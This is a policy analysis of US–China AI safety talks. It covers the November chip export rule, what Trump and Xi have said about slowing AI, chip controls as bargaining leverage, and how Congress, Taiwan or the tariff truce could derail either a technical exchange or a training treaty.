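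China's Foreign Ministry called the rule "typical economic coercion" and said it went against what the two sides had agreed (Xinhua's *U.S. chip export restrictions "typical economic coercion"* (2026)). The Commerce Ministry promised countermeasures if Washington persisted, according to Global Times' *China strongly opposes US restrictions on remote access to advanced semiconductors* (2026). In June it had made a similar complaint about an earlier tightening of the chip rules, but Global Times' report of it, *China urges US to correct erroneous practices* (2026), contains no threat of countermeasures.

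The rule came three days before Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen, timing that Xiao had advised against. A press release from the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security, *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), unusually attributes the text to the Treasury and the National Security Council. Politico reported that Bessent, who runs the AI dialogue, had pushed the rule through. In Global Times' *Chinese FM slams new US rule curbing China’s access to AI chips*, Chen Hong of East China Normal University blames "domestic political pressure and departmental power struggles".

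The summit went ahead anyway, and Xi still called for coordination on AI safety. The effect on the dialogue is less clear. Bessent and He Lifeng do not appear to have held a follow-up meeting on AI in Shenzhen, according to a South China Morning Post report relayed in The Free Press Journal's *Chinese Leaders Reject Calls From Anthropic & OpenAI To Slow Down*. Beijing may have held back in protest, although it had not broken off the wider trade consultations and received an American team for farm talks the following week. Alternatively, the AI teams may not have been ready.

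### Whether chips belong in the talks

MacCarthy and Schonander want export controls kept out of the AI dialogue. One reason is that American politicians who want tighter controls can then still support the talks. McGuire, for example, would tighten controls a great deal but says this need not "preclude co-operation with China on AI safety".

Chinese officials have tended to connect chip controls with cooperation on AI risk. Their delegation raised export controls in Geneva in 2024, and both ministries treated the November rule as a breach of what the leaders had agreed. He Weiwen of the Center for China and Globalization, a Beijing think tank, told Global Times that the United States must take concrete steps to deal with the friction it has caused. If Washington says it wants to slow Chinese AI and then proposes joint limits in the name of safety, Beijing has grounds to suspect that safety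 is a pretext.

Others would use the controls as leverage, for example by offering China better chips in return for safety measures. Sheehan and the Brookings paper both oppose such an offer. China can already buy Nvidia's second-tier chip, the H200, under licence, but Bessent says it has ordered few because it wants to build its own. If he is right, an offer of more H200s would be worth little. A more advanced chip might tempt Beijing, but it would also help China catch up.

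The other way is to tighten controls until China wants to negotiate, as McGuire proposes. But Beijing can't know that Washington would loosen them afterwards. Congress is negotiating over three bills that would tighten restrictions on chips and related technology, and may attach them to a defence bill that it must pass by the end of the year. If Congress writes controls into law, a president may no longer be able to trade them away.

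It makes sense to leave chip controls out of a technical exchange, because two teams can compare tests for biological misuse without discussing who may buy which chips. A treaty on training would have to address the controls, because it would limit compute and require each side to declare its chips, including any that China had obtained despite the controls. Negotiators would have to decide whether Washington could punish companies for chips they had declared honestly, and whether China could buy more chips for permitted uses.

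### What the two governments say about slowing down

Trump's statements on AI are mixed. In September, two days after Amodei called for the industry to slow down, Trump told reporters that whoever wins with AI wins (Stanciuc, 2026, *Trump rejects AI slowdown days after CEOs called for it*). He also insisted that he was not playing down the risks (ABC News, 2026, *OpenAI CEO calls for AI pacing*). VOA reports that at the APEC summit in November he opposed "any form of globalist regulation", then called the technology "almost completely good" and said "we have to watch it". During the same trip he talked of "joint guardrails" with China.

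These remarks are easier to reconcile if Trump objects mainly to rules that someone else could enforce. The White House accord he signed with technology companies in September is voluntary, and so far he has agreed with Xi only to talk, exchange warnings and keep humans involved in military decisions. A binding limit on training would be a large departure from these commitments.

Xi devoted one of the four main parts of his speech at the World Artificial Intelligence Conference in Shanghai in July to AI safety. According to Xiao, he called for laws, monitoring, early warning and emergency response systems, but in the passages she quotes he doesn't ask anyone to slow down. He has also urged the United Nations to take a leading role in regulating AI, and China has launched its own World AI Cooperation Organization. So Beijing is more open than Washington to international rules, at least in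 forums where the United States has less influence.

Senior Chinese advisers openly oppose a general slowdown. Gao Wen, who sits on a national advisory committee on AI strategy, said "Development is paramount" at a forum in Hong Kong after Amodei's latest essay. Gong Ke argued that evidence and the market should set the pace, rather than powerful people with vested interests. Neither man speaks for the government, but they would probably not say this in public if Xi were preparing to propose a pause.

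Gao made an exception for systems that could go beyond their original design limits or rewrite their own goals, and would accept restrictions on them. Amodei wants Congress to make developers wait 60 to 90 days before using their newest models to train the next ones, because AI that improves itself could escape human control. The two men disagree about the pace of AI in general, but they worry about some of the same systems. Officials could begin discussing limits with these systems.

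Trump rejects global rules and Xi prefers to work through the United Nations, so neither says he wants a treaty between only the two countries. MacCarthy and Schonander would leave both the Chinese organisation and a proposed American-led coalition on AI rules to separate talks. That is sensible for an exchange, but a treaty would eventually need other countries, and the two governments would then have to agree on who runs it.

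### What could end the talks

The dialogue depends heavily on Trump, Xi and the two officials they have put in charge of it. Wu Xinbo of Fudan University told Global Times that Republican losses in November's midterm elections had not changed Trump's basic approach to China. Trump leaves office in January 2029, and the next president may take a different approach.

The Democrats won the midterms, and the new Congress meets in January. *Why Trump will not yield to an AI slowdown* (Garekar, 2026) had described the previous Congress as divided and inactive on AI. The Business Times now thinks a safety law is more likely. The public seems to want more caution. In a September survey of 2,140 American adults, 64 per cent said AI was developing too quickly (IBTimes UK, *Bill O'Reilly Says Trump Is 'Not Scared' of AI*, 2026). Yassamin Ansari, a House Democrat, has called for an urgent pause in advanced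 AI and a ban on superintelligence.

A law that let the government halt a dangerous model would be a credible signal of American restraint, and could help cooperation more than most diplomacy. But Democrats have also attacked the administration for letting too many chips reach China. Maria Cantwell, the senior Democrat on the Senate's commerce committee, said the commerce secretary had undermined national security. Congress could easily tighten chip controls before it passes any safety law, and Beijing would notice that the controls came first.

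Congress can also stop an exchange directly. Since 2011 it has barred NASA from spending money on joint work with China without special approval. A similar budget provision could prevent CAISI's testers from taking part in exchanges with China.

**Taiwan.** Xi told Trump in Shenzhen to avoid major disruptions over Taiwan, and Trump replied that the United States does not support Taiwanese independence. Such disputes have halted earlier talks. In July 2024 China suspended nuclear arms control talks, which had started only the previous November, because of American arms sales to Taiwan.

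The trade truce expires on 10 January 2027. Trump has threatened new tariffs of up to 20 per cent on China and other economies, and Beijing has called the threat a political manoeuvre, according to headlines in Ámbito's *China y EEUU avanzan en negociaciones por el comercio agrícola*. Companies have until 19 January to comment on the chip rule, and the 90 days for existing data centres run out in mid-February if the rule took effect on schedule. The AI dialogue could therefore face a tariff dispute and a chip dispute within six weeks of each other, and Bessent and He Lifeng are responsible for all three.

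A spy case, a stolen model or a cyberattack could make contact with the other side politically impossible. In November, Jensen Huang resigned as Nvidia's chief executive amid a scandal involving an alleged Chinese spy, and the company reinstated him 11 days later, according to Random Lengths News' *Whoever Wins AI* (2026). Bessent said the allegations did not come up when Trump met Xi. The talks continued, but this was a mild test because the case did not involve the dialogue or anyone taking part in it.

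### What an exchange could survive and a treaty could not

A technical exchange can survive a tariff war if the governments move it out of the trade consultations. Testers can compare methods without a trade envoy, and two institutes could keep meeting under their own short written agreement. The exchange could also outlast a change of leader, since a new president would have little reason to cancel something cheap and useful. Congress is the greater danger because it could end the exchange with a single budget clause.

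Chance events can derail a treaty more easily than technical exchanges. To take effect, a treaty needs the support of both leaders and 67 US senators, and several calm years for negotiation and ratification. A new president or a crisis over Taiwan during that time could end the attempt.

An interruption over Taiwan would also damage a treaty more than a technical exchange. China suspended its talks with the United States on safety at sea for 20 months after Pelosi visited Taiwan in 2022. A technical exchange could restart after a gap that long, though the testers would lose time and some contacts. But if inspectors stayed out of Chinese and American data centres for 20 months, either country would have time for six forbidden training runs of 100 days each. The other country would probably abandon the limits long before the inspectors returned. A treaty would therefore need inspections that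 continue during a political crisis, or equipment that keeps recording when nobody is allowed to visit.

An AI accident could push the two countries toward cooperation. Garekar thinks major safety legislation or global cooperation are unlikely until there is a serious incident. The Cuban missile crisis did more for the test ban than years of talks among experts had. But Kennedy and Khrushchev both knew what had nearly happened. If an AI system shut down a city's power and each government blamed the other, the accident could just as easily end the dialogue.
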